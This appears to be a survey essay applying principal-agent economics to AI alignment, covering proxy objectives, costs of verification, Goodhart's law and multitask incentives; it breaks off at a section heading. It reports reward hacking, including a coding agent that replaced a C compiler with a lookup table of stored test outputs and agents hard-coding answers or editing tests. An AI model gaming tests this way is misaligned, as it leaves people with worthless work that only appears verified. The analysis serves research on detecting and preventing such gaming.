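# Economic models of incentives and proxy objectives in AI alignment

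## Background: principals, agents, proxies and verification

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want them to do. Much of the difficulty is in measurement. Developers train and judge a system by scores, but a score is only a proxy for what they care about, as a passed test is for working software or a high rating is for a helpful answer. Economists have long studied the same difficulty among people. In principal-agent theory, one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent), cannot see everything the agent does, and often has to pay by some imperfect measure of the result. Shareholders and managers have this relationship. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that users and AI agents have it too, and that economists can treat alignment as another principal-agent problem.

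### A compiler built to pass its tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a principal, an agent, a proxy and a way to verify the work. It gave coding agents (language models with tools for editing files and running programs) thirty large programming tasks, each with a written specification and a set of tests that the agent could run as often as it liked. A second, held-out set of tests combined the features that the visible tests checked one at a time, but required nothing beyond the specification.

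One task was to write a compiler for the programming language C. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler, 7,900 lines long, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program wrapped around Codex selects the candidate with the best visible score, so it chose the table. It used the tests only to choose among finished programs, not to train a model.

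The person who wants the compiler is the principal, and Codex, together with its search program, is the agent. The true objective is a compiler that handles the C programs people will write. The proxy, a measurable stand-in for that objective, is the share of visible tests passed. Reward hacking means obtaining a high score on the proxy without achieving the true objective. Zhao and colleagues measure it as the visible score minus the held-out score, which gives 97 points for the table and 10 for the real compiler. Verification means finding out whether an output that scores well also meets the true objective. Its cost, *c*, is here the cost of writing and running the second set of tests. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this second set is also finite, so a small gap does not prove that a program is correct. More thorough verification generally costs more.

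Outright exploits like the table were rare in these experiments. Far more often an agent built parts that worked singly and failed together. One SQL database passed every visible test and 35% of the held-out ones, because its separate pieces could not pass information to each other. (Economists have a human version of this in multitask theory, where effort drifts towards the parts of a job that the measure counts.)

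Researchers disagree about what counts as "reward hacking". In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two commercial coding agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable software library. In twelve of the eighteen runs, the agents could run 222 behavioural tests while they worked. In seven of those twelve, the agent put some or all of the tested behaviour into a throwaway demo and left the matching part of the library unused or missing, yet scored 221 or 222. Ma and colleagues decline to call this reward hacking, because a correct library would have passed every test. It does count under the broad definition, which economic analysis requires because a principal who ends up with an unusable library has lost the same amount whether or not anyone would call the agent's behaviour cheating.

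### What the principal cannot see, and what that costs

Economists classify these problems by what the principal does not know. Moral hazard is the problem of hidden action, a standard definition that *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) applies to AI. For example, a developer who reads only the test report cannot tell whether Codex wrote a compiler or a lookup table. Adverse selection is the problem of hidden type: the principal does not know the agent's abilities or aims when choosing it. This problem also arises in SpecBench, where every model came close to full marks on the visible tests but the held-out scores diverged sharply. The visible scores would therefore have given a developer almost no basis for choosing a model.

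When economists call an outcome "verifiable", they usually mean that a third party such as a court could confirm it, so an employer may know that the work was bad but be unable to prove it. In the AI literature, verification mostly means the more basic step of the principal finding out whether the work was good.

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gives the classic account of what delegation costs, using company managers as the agents. It defines agency cost as the sum of the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on bonding (guarantees that it will not act against the principal), and the residual loss, which is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions are not the best ones for her. Monitoring includes control as well as observation, so for the compiler it would cover both the held-out tests and a rule that bars the agent from running GCC.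 Bonding fits less well, since Codex has no money to put up. The nearest equivalent is a vendor that pays for a guarantee and recovers the expense in its price. With invented figures, if the developer spends $2,000 on checking, pays $500 extra for the guarantee, and loses $1,500 to the remaining bugs, her agency cost is $4,000.

Total agency costs can be positive even under good management. Jensen and Meckling point out that nobody can ensure perfect decisions from an agent at zero cost, and past some point another dollar of checking prevents less than a dollar of harm.

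Agency rent is a gain to the agent, while agency cost is a loss to the principal. The economist Robin Hanson describes agency rent in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* as the extra that an agent can earn when the principal and rival agents cannot see everything it knows and does. A human contractor who delivered the lookup table and collected the fee for a compiler would earn such a rent. Codex gains nothing obvious, but the developer is just as badly off. Human agents do not always earn a rent from hidden action either, because if enough contractors compete for the job, they may bid the fee down until nothing extra is left.

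### How a model gets its proxy

In the compiler case, the proxy acted on a model that had already been trained. Developers also build proxies into training through reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a reward function gives each attempt a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward function works like an incomplete contract, which does not specify what should happen in every case.

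For code, the reward can come from an automatic check. *The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) describes one way to produce such checks in bulk. The team takes a bug fix that programmers have already accepted on the code-sharing site GitHub, separates the repair from the tests that came with it, and restores the software to its broken state. The model attempts the repair, a script runs the tests, and the reward depends on whether they pass. The team accepts a script only if it fails on the broken version and passes on the repaired one. Even then, the tests may not check what was requested. The team found some that checked behaviour unrelated to the task, and others that passed only if the output reproduced the original programmer's typing errors.

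*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) provides a cleaner research set-up. The researchers trained four open models, of 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,461 competition problems. The reward combined a bonus for correct formatting with a pass signal from a leaky checker, which a program can satisfy without solving the problem. A strict checker scored the same programs for auditing only, and its scores were not used in training. In this set-up, training does reward passing the tests, and the researchers can compare the proxy with a measure closer to the true objective.

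Most of what people ask of a chatbot has no test suite, so developers turn to human ratings. In the usual method a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. From many such choices the developers train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single score *r*. They fit it so that the difference between two scores predicts the rater's choice:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

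Equal scores mean even odds, and if A scores 2 points higher, the rater should pick it about 88% of the time. The reward model then replaces the raters and scores far more answers than people could read, while reinforcement learning pushes those scores up. The reward model's score is a proxy for the rater's choice, which is itself a proxy for what is actually useful.

A better proxy is hard to find because, according to the Qwen Team, a training signal should be easy to scale, faithful to what the user meant, and hard to game, and most existing methods manage only two of these. Unit tests scale well and are fairly hard to game, but they cover only a small part of what the user wanted. A language model acting as judge scales well and is more faithful, but a model in training can learn to exploit it. Expert human review is faithful and hard to game, but there is no way to get enough of it.

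Extra checking can still achieve a lot. When the team filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored how its agents reached their answers, the share of tasks solved through illegitimate shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56% across three variants of a standard benchmark, and the share solved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The developer reported these figures for its own models. The team expects it will have to keep rebuilding its checks as the models improve, which would make *c* a recurring expense.

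No single check is best in every setting. On programming problems where cheating was easy, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared held-out tests, a language-model judge and a detector for edits to the test files. The judge did very well on the unambiguous cases, and held-out tests added little. In SpecBench, however, held-out tests exposed the failures. A plausible reason is that agents in *EvilGenie* could cheat by hard-coding the expected answers or altering the tests, which a reader can spot in the code, whereas the typical SpecBench failure shows up only when someone runs the parts together.

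### Goodhart's law

What happened to the compiler's test score is usually called Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in a 1997 article on auditing British universities.

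Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms that the slogan runs together:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the true objective plus random error, so whoever selects the highest scores also selects for lucky errors.
- Extremal: selection pushes into unusual territory, where the old relation between proxy and objective no longer holds.
- Causal: the principal's own intervention breaks the link, as when a teacher raises the grades by rewriting them.
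- Adversarial: somebody with different aims acts on the proxy, as in the (possibly legendary) story of colonial India, where people bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

The regressional kind is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but on its own it is fairly mild. Suppose the objective and the error both follow bell curves with equal spread. A candidate that scores 20 points above average is then, on average, only 10 points better than average, but the higher score still points to the better candidate. The lookup table scored higher than the real compiler and was worthless, so the regressional kind cannot fully explain that result. It could be the extremal kind, because passing tests goes with working among the programs that people ordinarily write, and the search found a different sort of program. It could also be the adversarial kind, if Codex had an aim of its own or one that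 the scoring gave it. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the forms often occur together. Which of these two applies depends on whether a trained model has aims in the economist's sense.

### Choosing the rules

Much of principal-agent theory is about how one principal should pay one agent, given what she can observe. In mechanism design, the whole set of rules is open to choice: who reports what, whose claims are checked, and what follows from the result. The designer assumes that the participants know things she does not and will act in their own interest, and she looks for rules that lead them to produce the outcome she wants. The textbook example is a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays, so she does best to bid what the item is worth to her, and the seller learns this value, which he could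 not have found out by asking.

For the compiler, this means the developer could also keep part of the test suite secret, or reward a second agent for each valid C program that the first agent's compiler mishandles. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues for applying the theory to systems of many AI agents. It also argues that recent terms for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own, describe behaviour that the mechanism design literature had already defined. It may well be right about the definitions, but the remedies in that literature may not carry over, because they work on agents that respond to incentives, and a trained model may or may not be one.

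### The question, and what could answer it

The value of the 97% test report to the developer depends on *p*, the probability that an output with this score is good, *G*, her gain from a good output, and *L*, her loss from a bad one. If finding out whether the output is good costs more than the answer is worth to her, she will either use the program unchecked or not delegate the job. The question is then whether alignment fails when a proxy is worth less than it costs to verify. It may not, because an unchecked proxy may be good enough. Alignment may also fail where checking costs little, for instance if the harm falls on people who have no say in whether anyone checks.

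The evidence on proxy objectives comes from formal models, experiments and observation, which support different sorts of claim. Hanson doubts that smarter agents are worse for the principal, because economists' models typically assume perfectly rational agents and still find only modest rents and failures. This inference from theorems applies to AI systems only to the extent that the theorems' assumptions hold for them. Experimental results on whether more capable agents make the problem worse are mixed. Pan and colleagues found in 2022, in a passage that Kolt quotes, that more capable agents often reached a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward, while Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models. Both results can be right, since Pan and colleagues trained their agents on the flawed reward, whereas Zhao and colleagues gave flawed tests to models that others had already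 trained. Observation of systems in use can reveal behaviour that nobody staged, but it rarely shows what the same system would have done under a different proxy. Most of the evidence on verification is formal.

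## Theory: when checking a proxy is worth its cost

The claim that alignment fails when a proxy's value falls below its verification cost could mean three things, any of which can be true while the other two are false. The first is that an output is worth less than it costs to check. The second is that the proxy, as a source of information, is worth less than it costs to keep accurate. The third is that the agent would gain more from gaming the proxy than it would lose if the principal caught it.

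Nobody seems to have published the claim in these exact words. The closest model, in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), compares the cost of having a person check an AI system's work with the most anyone would pay for the check. Whether the agent gains from gaming the proxy depends on audits and penalties, and on whether a trained model responds to them at all. Working out whether checking is worthwhile for the principal takes only some arithmetic.

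### The principal's choice

An output arrives with a high score. The principal can use it unchecked, in which case she gains *G* with probability *p* and loses *L* otherwise. She can pay *c* to find out whether it is good and use it only if it is. Or she can withhold it and get nothing. Her expected payoffs are:

- use unchecked: $pG - (1-p)L$
- check first: $pG - c$
- withhold: $0$

Checking beats unchecked use when *c* is less than $(1-p)L$, the expected loss that the check prevents. It beats withholding when *c* is less than $pG$. So checking is best when

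$$c < \min\{(1-p)L,\; pG\}$$

With a gain of 100 and a loss of 400, the choice comes out as follows.

| *p* | *c* | Use unchecked | Check first | Withhold | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 0 | Check |
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 0 | Use unchecked |
| 0.7 | 50 | −50 | 20 | 0 | Check |
| 0.7 | 80 | −50 | −10 | 0 | Withhold |

The right-hand side of the inequality is the most she should pay for a check. It is zero when the output is certain to be good or bad, and with these stakes it peaks at 80, when *p* is 0.8. If a check costs more than 80, she should never buy one. If it costs 50, she should check whenever *p* is between 0.5 and 0.875.

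Now suppose "alignment fails" means that the principal uses outputs and ends up worse off than if she had never delegated. Alignment doesn't necessarily fail in this sense when a proxy is worth less than it costs to verify. In the last row of the table, a high-scoring output is worth 70 even to someone who can tell good outputs from bad, and telling them apart costs 80. A careful principal withholds the output, so she misses some gains but suffers no harm.

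A principal can also lose money when the proxy's value stays above its verification cost. Suppose a check costs 50 and she measured *p* at 0.9 last year, but it has since dropped to 0.7 without her knowing. She uses the outputs unchecked, expecting 50 from each, and gets −50 on average. Checking would have left her with 20, so the proxy's value never fell below its verification cost. She lost money because her estimate of *p* was out of date.

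A few spot checks would have corrected her estimate. If the estimate is still right, each check lowers her payoff from 50 to 40, so forty checks lower her total payoff by 400. If *p* has dropped to 0.7, she should expect about twelve bad outputs among the forty instead of four, which is hard to miss. A loss of 400 is fairly small compared with losing 50 on every output for as long as the mistake lasts.

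Paying to keep the proxy accurate is a separate decision from paying to check outputs. Suppose half of all outputs are good and a check costs 50. Without scores, the principal earns nothing, because using an output unchecked yields −150 and checking it yields 0. With scores that make *p* equal to 0.9 among the high scorers, she earns 50 on each of those. If she lets the scores decay until *p* is 0.7, she can still earn 20 on each by checking, so accuracy is worth 30 per high-scoring output. If maintaining it with new hidden tests or fresh ratings would cost 40 per output, she does better to let the proxy decay and check the outputs one at a time, which is still profitable.

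Economists have treated checking as something to ration since Robert Townsend's 1979 paper on costly state verification, in which a borrower knows what his project earned and the lender must pay for an inspection to find out. If the lender cannot inspect at random, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The borrower owes a fixed sum, say 110, and the lender inspects only when the borrower claims he can't pay it. A borrower who earned 150 gains nothing by claiming 80, since the inspection would reveal the rest, and the lender saves the cost of inspecting everyone who pays in full. This saving may not carry over to AI systems. A borrower is tempted to report too little, but an agent rewarded for its score gains from a high one, so the outputs that need checking are the ones the principal wants to use.

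Yoram Barzel's 1982 paper on measurement cost is about who should do the measuring. If a hundred customers each spend 50 checking the same software, they spend 5,000 to learn what the seller could have established once. Barzel explained warranties and brand names partly as ways to avoid this waste, because they let buyers skip the measuring. An AI vendor's guarantee could do the same, provided the vendor can pay when something goes wrong.

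### Why *p* falls when someone optimises the proxy

The arithmetic so far treats *p* as fixed, but developers select and train for high scores, which can change how many of the high-scoring outputs are good. The simplest method is best-of-*n* sampling, which OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes as sampling *n* times and keeping whichever output the proxy scores highest.

Suppose each attempt at a program has a 1% chance of being a good program that scores 95, a 0.1% chance of being a worthless exploit that scores 100, and otherwise scores poorly. If the developer makes a single attempt and it scores well, it is good 91% of the time. If she makes 100 attempts and the best one scores well, it is good 86% of the time. With 1,000 attempts, this falls to 37%, because at least one exploit has probably turned up and it outscores every real program. The program generator is the same in all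 three cases and nobody has tried to cheat, but the principal's best decision changes with the number of attempts. At the earlier stakes, with a check that costs 50, the principal should use the single attempt unchecked, check the best of 100, and withhold the best of 1,000.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a small experiment. Each task was to find a hidden four-step program in a toy language with six instructions. A candidate's true quality was the share of eight test cases it got right. The proxy was a simple statistical judge that scored programs only by their length and which instructions they contained, without running them. A single random candidate got about 8% of the cases right. Running 2,048 candidates and choosing the best raised this to 83%. Choosing by the judge's score improved true quality up to about 512 candidates, but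 by 2,048 it had fallen back to 10%, while the judge's scores kept rising. When Reddy M and Karmakar repeated the test in a much richer language, true quality levelled off but did not drop.

A drop isn't inevitable in theory either. Reddy M and Karmakar prove that if quality and score follow a joint bell curve with correlation *ρ*, then

$$E[\text{quality of the pick}] = \rho \times E[\text{highest score}]$$

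where both are in standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of 100 candidates scores about 2.5 and has a quality of about 1.25. The best of 1,000 scores about 3.2 and has a quality of about 1.6. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law: the extra selection buys less than the scores suggest, but it still buys better outputs, and *p* goes up.

The key factor is how often the proxy is wildly wrong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that if large errors are much more common than a bell curve allows, and more common than comparably large differences in true quality, then among the top scores a higher score goes with a lower true value. This happens because a very high score then usually comes from a large error rather than outstanding quality. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* reaches a similar result for a proxy that equals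 true value plus independent noise. A reviewer of that post objected that independence is implausible, because people mostly worry about proxies that work in ordinary situations and behave differently elsewhere. The objection is fair, and the compiler that was really a lookup table fits it well. The theorems show that *p* can fall under selection and give some conditions under which it does, but they don't show that any particular AI system meets those conditions.

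A proxy can also fail because it leaves something out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model an agent with limited resources and an incomplete proxy, and give a condition under which maximising the proxy eventually makes the principal worse off. *Against Proxy* disputes the condition and proposes two others.

Training both selects outputs and changes what the model produces. When Reddy M and Karmakar trained a model by reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on the real tests fell by 90%. In a second arm, they refitted the reward model during training on a 10% stream of real execution results, and the final real performance was about six times that of the fixed arm. In settings like this, where running a program reveals whether it works, keeping the proxy up to date seems well worth the effort.

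### Checking as the scarce input

Catalini and colleagues scale the principal's problem up to a whole economy. They give every task two costs. The cost to automate it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of having a person verify the result is

$$c_H = \frac{w \times t}{S}$$

where *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is the time it takes for the truth about an output to come out, and *S* is the expert's accumulated experience. The truth about a compiler error comes out in milliseconds, and the truth about a venture-capital investment can take years. An agent takes over a task when automating it costs less than the human wage. People can afford to verify the task when $c_H$ is below the verification budget *B*, the most that anyone is willing to pay for the check. This gives four zones of work:

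| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. It is an imperfect gauge of risk. Suppose that, of ten tasks, agents can do six cheaply, people can afford to verify six, and only three are in both groups. The gap is zero, but the Runaway Risk Zone contains the three tasks that agents can do cheaply and people can't afford to verify. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the size of that zone drives the danger. They use the gap as a rough measure because it and the size of the zone converge in the long run, when agents can do almost everything.

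They prove that as computing power grows, the share of tasks that agents can do approaches 100%, while the share that is both automated and verified can never exceed what people have the resources to check. The proof takes a few lines because computing power appears in the formula for automation but not in the formula for verification, so most of the conclusion follows directly from assuming those two formulas.

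Human checking may even get more expensive. In the model, experts build up experience by doing ordinary work or by practising in simulations, and the stock wears away over time. In the long run it settles at

$$S^* = \frac{T_m + T_{sim}}{d}$$

where $T_m$ is time spent on ordinary work, $T_{sim}$ is time spent on practice, and *d* is the rate at which experience fades. With values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the stock is 6. If agents take over most of the ordinary work and $T_m$ falls to 0.1, the stock falls to 2 and every check costs three times as much. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop": firms stop hiring beginners, and later find that they have too few experts to check the machines.

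The model has an equation for alignment too. Human oversight raises it and the measurability gap wears it down, so that it settles at

$$\tau^* = \frac{T_{nm}}{T_{nm} + \eta\,\Delta m}$$

Here $T_{nm}$ is the time people spend on steering and verification, $\Delta m$ is the gap (when it is positive), and *η* is how quickly an unsupervised system drifts. With *η* at 1 and a gap of 0.4, spending 10% of available time on steering and verification gives 20% alignment, and spending 50% gives 56%. Catalini and colleagues chose this equation rather than deriving it from how training works, and nobody has measured *η*, so it's best to read the equation as a statement that alignment needs continual work.

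The budget *B* is the part of the model closest to the principal's choice, but comparing the two reveals two problems. In the earlier arithmetic, the most she would pay for a check depends on *p*, and is only 4 when the gain is 100, the loss is 400 and *p* is 0.99. A task can therefore land in the Runaway Risk Zone because the agent is so reliable that checks aren't worth buying. The zones also leave out the option to withhold. A principal who faces a *p* of 0.7 and a check that costs 80 does not have to deploy the agent, however cheap the agent is. Catalini and colleagues expect her to deploy it anyway when other people bear enough of the loss that her own share is smaller than the cost of the check.

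### Can checking become much cheaper?

All of this depends on human checking staying expensive. Catalini and colleagues list several ways to reduce its cost: tools that summarise an agent's behaviour so that an expert can follow it, simulated practice for the people who check, and tamper-proof records of how an agent produced its output. They also accept that checking is naturally far cheaper than doing the work in some fields, such as protein folding and mathematical proofs. But they claim that human time can't grow as fast as machine output.

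Human verification stays scarce partly by definition. Once a machine can run a check, such as a unit test, Catalini and colleagues count it as execution, so human verification includes only what nobody has yet automated. For a principal who only wants to know whether the software works, a passed test and an expert's opinion both count towards *c*.

The formula for human checking is also questionable, because it includes the expert's wages for the whole time until the truth comes out, as if the expert were working throughout. Catalini and colleagues defend this by arguing that whoever approves an output is liable for it in the meantime. That makes sense for a fund manager, but in other cases the result may take a long time to arrive and require very little labour. Experience can also make checking more expensive, because experienced people charge more. If wages rise with experience to the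 power of 1.5, an expert with four times the experience needs a quarter of the time but charges eight times as much, so the check costs twice as much.

Reddy M and Karmakar are more hopeful. They argue that checking often takes much less effort than generating, and that the most successful training methods already depend on this. A small proof-checking program can confirm a long proof that took enormous effort to find, and persuasive wording can't make it accept a false one. Reddy M and Karmakar admit three limits. Nobody knows how to turn a claim like "this drug target is promising" into something a proof checker can verify. Learned checkers get worse as models optimise against them. And requiring a checkable format may rule out good ideas that don't fit it.

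A check also costs less per output when many outputs share it. A hidden test suite that costs 10,000 to write adds 1,000 to the cost of each output if it checks ten outputs, and 10 if it checks a thousand. The saving shrinks each time the developer has to replace the suite.

In the model of Catalini and colleagues, having one AI system check another makes things worse, even though it pushes the measured cost of verification towards zero as computing power grows. They argue that a checker trained on the same data as the agent shares its blind spots, so it approves the agent's most plausible mistakes. They represent this with a penalty that multiplies the rate of drift, and they assume the penalty is large.

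The principal's arithmetic gives a less one-sided answer. Let *m* be the share of bad outputs that the checker misses, and suppose that it never rejects a good one. Her payoff from using whatever passes is

$$pG - (1-p)mL - c$$

A poor check can be worth having if its price is low. If *p* is 0.9 and an AI checker costs 1 and misses 80% of bad outputs, the principal gets 57 with the checker and 50 from using the outputs unchecked. But she can lose if she overrates the checker. If *p* is 0.7 and she believes that it misses only 10% of bad outputs, she expects 57. If it really misses 80%, she gets −27. She would have done better to withhold the outputs, or to pay a person 50 for a proper check and keep 20. Shared blind spots are therefore most dangerous where the principal uses the AI checker to justify delegating work that she would otherwise have withheld or had a person check.

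The size of the blind spots has to be measured. On two standard sets of programming problems, Reddy M and Karmakar found that a weak language-model judge became less reliable as they selected harder for its approval, and that a stronger judge held up significantly better. This suggests that the penalty depends on the checker and the difficulty of the task.

### Workers who decide how much to check

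In many organisations the person who decides whether to check isn't the one who bears most of the loss. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model an employee who has an AI system available. She is the employer's agent and, if she delegates, the AI system's principal. She chooses whether to hand over the task and how much effort to put into checking the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. When she delegates, the probability of success is

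$$p_a + (1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,p_w$$

where $p_a$ and $p_w$ are the success rates of the AI system and the worker, and $\phi(s)$ is the chance that checking with effort *s* reveals an error. Huang and colleagues prove that her best choice is always one of three: do the task by hand, delegate without checking, or delegate and check. They also prove that a tiny difference in her ability can move her abruptly from one to another, which they call a phase transition.

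In their illustrative settings, the AI system succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. The employer gains 14 and loses 12, and bears 30% of the cost of her effort. If doing the task by hand costs the worker 1.15 and she is bad at spotting errors, she does it by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. As she gets better at spotting errors, she eventually switches to delegating everything and checking it, and her success rate drops to about 72%. At the switching point she is indifferent, because the effort she saves matters as much to her as the drop in her success rate. The employer cares more about success and less about her effort, so a slight improvement in her checking that makes her switch leaves it about 0.6 worse off.

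A better AI system can have the same effect. Suppose its success rate rises from 65% to 70%, and take a worker who can barely spot errors and who values avoiding the effort of the task at 1. At 65%, she does the work by hand. At 70%, the effort she saves outweighs the drop in her success rate from 75% to 70%, so she delegates without checking. She gains 0.3 and the employer loses 1. She makes this choice carefully and with an accurate view of the AI system. Huang and colleagues find that if she overestimated it, she would delegate too much in even more cases.

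The abruptness comes from assuming that her payoff is a straight-line function of how much she delegates, so she never wants to delegate half a task. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows with the amount of delegation, she delegates partially over a middle range and the transition becomes smooth, but the conflict with the employer's interests remains. The theory therefore supports the prediction that oversight will sometimes fall too low better than the prediction that it will collapse suddenly.

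Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate the model's quantities from real data, using a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician was fully correct on 44.7% of cases without AI help and 39.5% with it, and took about a third less time when using it. The AI system alone was fully correct on 36.8%. These results are consistent with a worker who saves effort and accepts more errors, but the accuracy figures differ by only one to three cases. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration and do not claim it validates the model.

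### What the inequality takes for granted

The principal's inequality needs *G*, *L* and *c* in the same currency. With *p* at 0.9 and a check that costs 50, she should check if a bad output would cost her more than 500. If the bad output is a missed diagnosis or a wrongful arrest, she may have no defensible way to say whether the cost is 400 or 600, and she should check only if it is 600. The inequality also leaves out some duties. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) point out in *Redrawing the AI Map* that organisations often need a responsible party who can defend an output afterwards, and that this responsibility can be hard to pass on to a supplier. An auditor who signs a set of accounts may have to review them whatever *p* is.

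She also needs to know *L*, and the possible loss needs to have a limit. Suppose that most bad outputs cause a loss of 400, but one in a thousand causes a loss of a million. The average loss is then about 1,400, and unchecked use with *p* at 0.9 yields an average of −50 instead of the 50 she expected. She is unlikely to learn this from experience, because even after a hundred bad outputs there is a 90% chance that she has not seen a million-unit loss. If the worst case has no limit, the average may not exist, and she needs some other rule, such as never using an unchecked output for certain tasks.

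The basic formula assumes that a check reveals the truth. Real checks miss some bad outputs, as the AI checker did above, and reject some good ones. If a check wrongly rejects a fifth of good outputs, then at a *p* of 0.7 it costs the principal another 14 per output, leaving her 6 of the 20 she would have earned with a perfect check at a price of 50. If the developer keeps selecting whatever passes the check, it becomes part of the proxy, and the principal needs another check.

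Another assumption is that she can change her mind. Suppose she cannot check individual outputs, and *p* is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.7. Unchecked use is worth nothing on average, so under the formula she is indifferent between using the system and not using it. But suppose she can learn *p* by waiting one period, and would then use nine outputs if it is 0.9 and none if it is 0.7. Waiting is then worth 225. If she can stop at any time, she can also learn *p* by using the system, so her initial choice matters little. If deployment is irreversible, starting now means giving up the 225.

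Finally, the inequality treats *p* as independent of how much she checks. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), the weight that an agent puts on the proxy falls as the owner verifies more:

$$\psi(s) = \psi_{\text{base}}\,e^{-s}$$

The cost of verification rises with the square of its intensity *s*. Raising the intensity from zero to 0.7 roughly halves the weight on the proxy. Raising it to 1.4 halves the weight again but quadruples the total cost. An effect like this can change the principal's decision. If a check costs 45 and *p* stays at 0.9, checking yields 45, so she should use the outputs unchecked for 50. If regular checking raises *p* to 0.96, it yields 51 and she should check. But a model that trains against a check may instead learn to produce bad outputs that pass it, which lowers the share of passing outputs that are good. She can't tell which will happen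 from an estimate of *p* made before she started checking.

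## Theory: how a partial measure redirects effort

An agent that works for a score has to divide its effort between what the score covers and what it leaves out. This division helps determine *p*, the probability, before any checks, that a high-scoring output is good. Economists have modelled this since the early 1990s, and more recent work adapts their models to AI. In some models, the principal loses a modest share of the value she could have had without a partial measure, while in others the loss has no limit. Both results are theorems, so which one applies to a given system depends on which assumptions fit it.

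### Why a weak bonus can beat a strong one

In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of an agent with several tasks. The agent chooses how much effort to put into each task, and effort on one makes effort on the others more tiring. The principal has noisy measures of some tasks and no measure of the rest. She pays a salary plus a bonus for measured performance.

Take a teacher who prepares pupils for a test and also teaches them to reason. The school can measure only the test results. Suppose the teacher gets 3 units of satisfaction from each unit of effort on either task, plus a bonus *b* for each unit spent on the test. If the two efforts are $t_1$ and $t_2$, and their cost to him is $\tfrac{1}{2}(t_1^2 + t_2^2 + t_1 t_2)$, he does best to choose

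$$t_1 = 2 + \tfrac{4}{3}b, \qquad t_2 = 2 - \tfrac{2}{3}b$$

Suppose also that pupils need both kinds of teaching, so that what they gain is the product of the two efforts.

| Bonus | Effort on the test | Effort on reasoning | Total effort | Pupils' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Each increase in the bonus makes the teacher work harder and improves the test results. But the pupils gain most at a bonus of 0.75 and gain nothing at a bonus of 3. If their gain were the sum of the two efforts, every increase would have helped them. The harm therefore depends on how much the principal needs the unmeasured task.

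Holmström and Milgrom prove a stronger result for an agent who doesn't care how he divides his effort between tasks. Any bonus on the measured task then draws all of his effort there, so if the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract is a fixed salary. They also suggest giving measured and unmeasured tasks to different people, because a bonus for one person can't draw effort away from the other's job.

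A salary works only because the agent will do some unmeasured work without a reward for it. Something similar may be true of a language model, which learns from a large body of human writing before any reinforcement learning. Light training on a proxy may preserve most of what the model learned from that writing, much as a small bonus leaves the teacher some time to teach reasoning.

### Measures that respond to the wrong actions

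A measure can track value closely and still be a poor basis for rewards. George Baker showed in 1992 that a measure's usefulness for rewards depends on whether the agent's actions move the measure and the value together. A shop's sales and its number of visitors both rise in good weather, so they may be almost perfectly correlated from day to day. But if the owner pays the manager for each visitor, the manager can give away coffee and fill the shop with people who buy nothing.

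Suppose an agent can put effort into useful work or into gaming, and both raise the measure equally. The principal values only the useful work. Each kind of effort costs the agent half its square, and the principal has to cover that cost through the agent's pay. If she pays 1 per unit of the measure, the agent does 1 unit of each. She gets 1 unit of value but covers effort costs of 1, so she keeps nothing. If she pays 0.5, the agent does half a unit of each, and she keeps 0.25. With a measure that excluded gaming, she could keep 0.5. Weak incentives are therefore best here too, even though the measure includes everything she values.

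A benchmark's past correlation with usefulness is weak evidence of what will happen once developers train on it, partly because the correlation comes from models that weren't trained to raise their scores on it. Training on the benchmark can reward ways of raising the score that don't make a model more useful.

### An index of distortion

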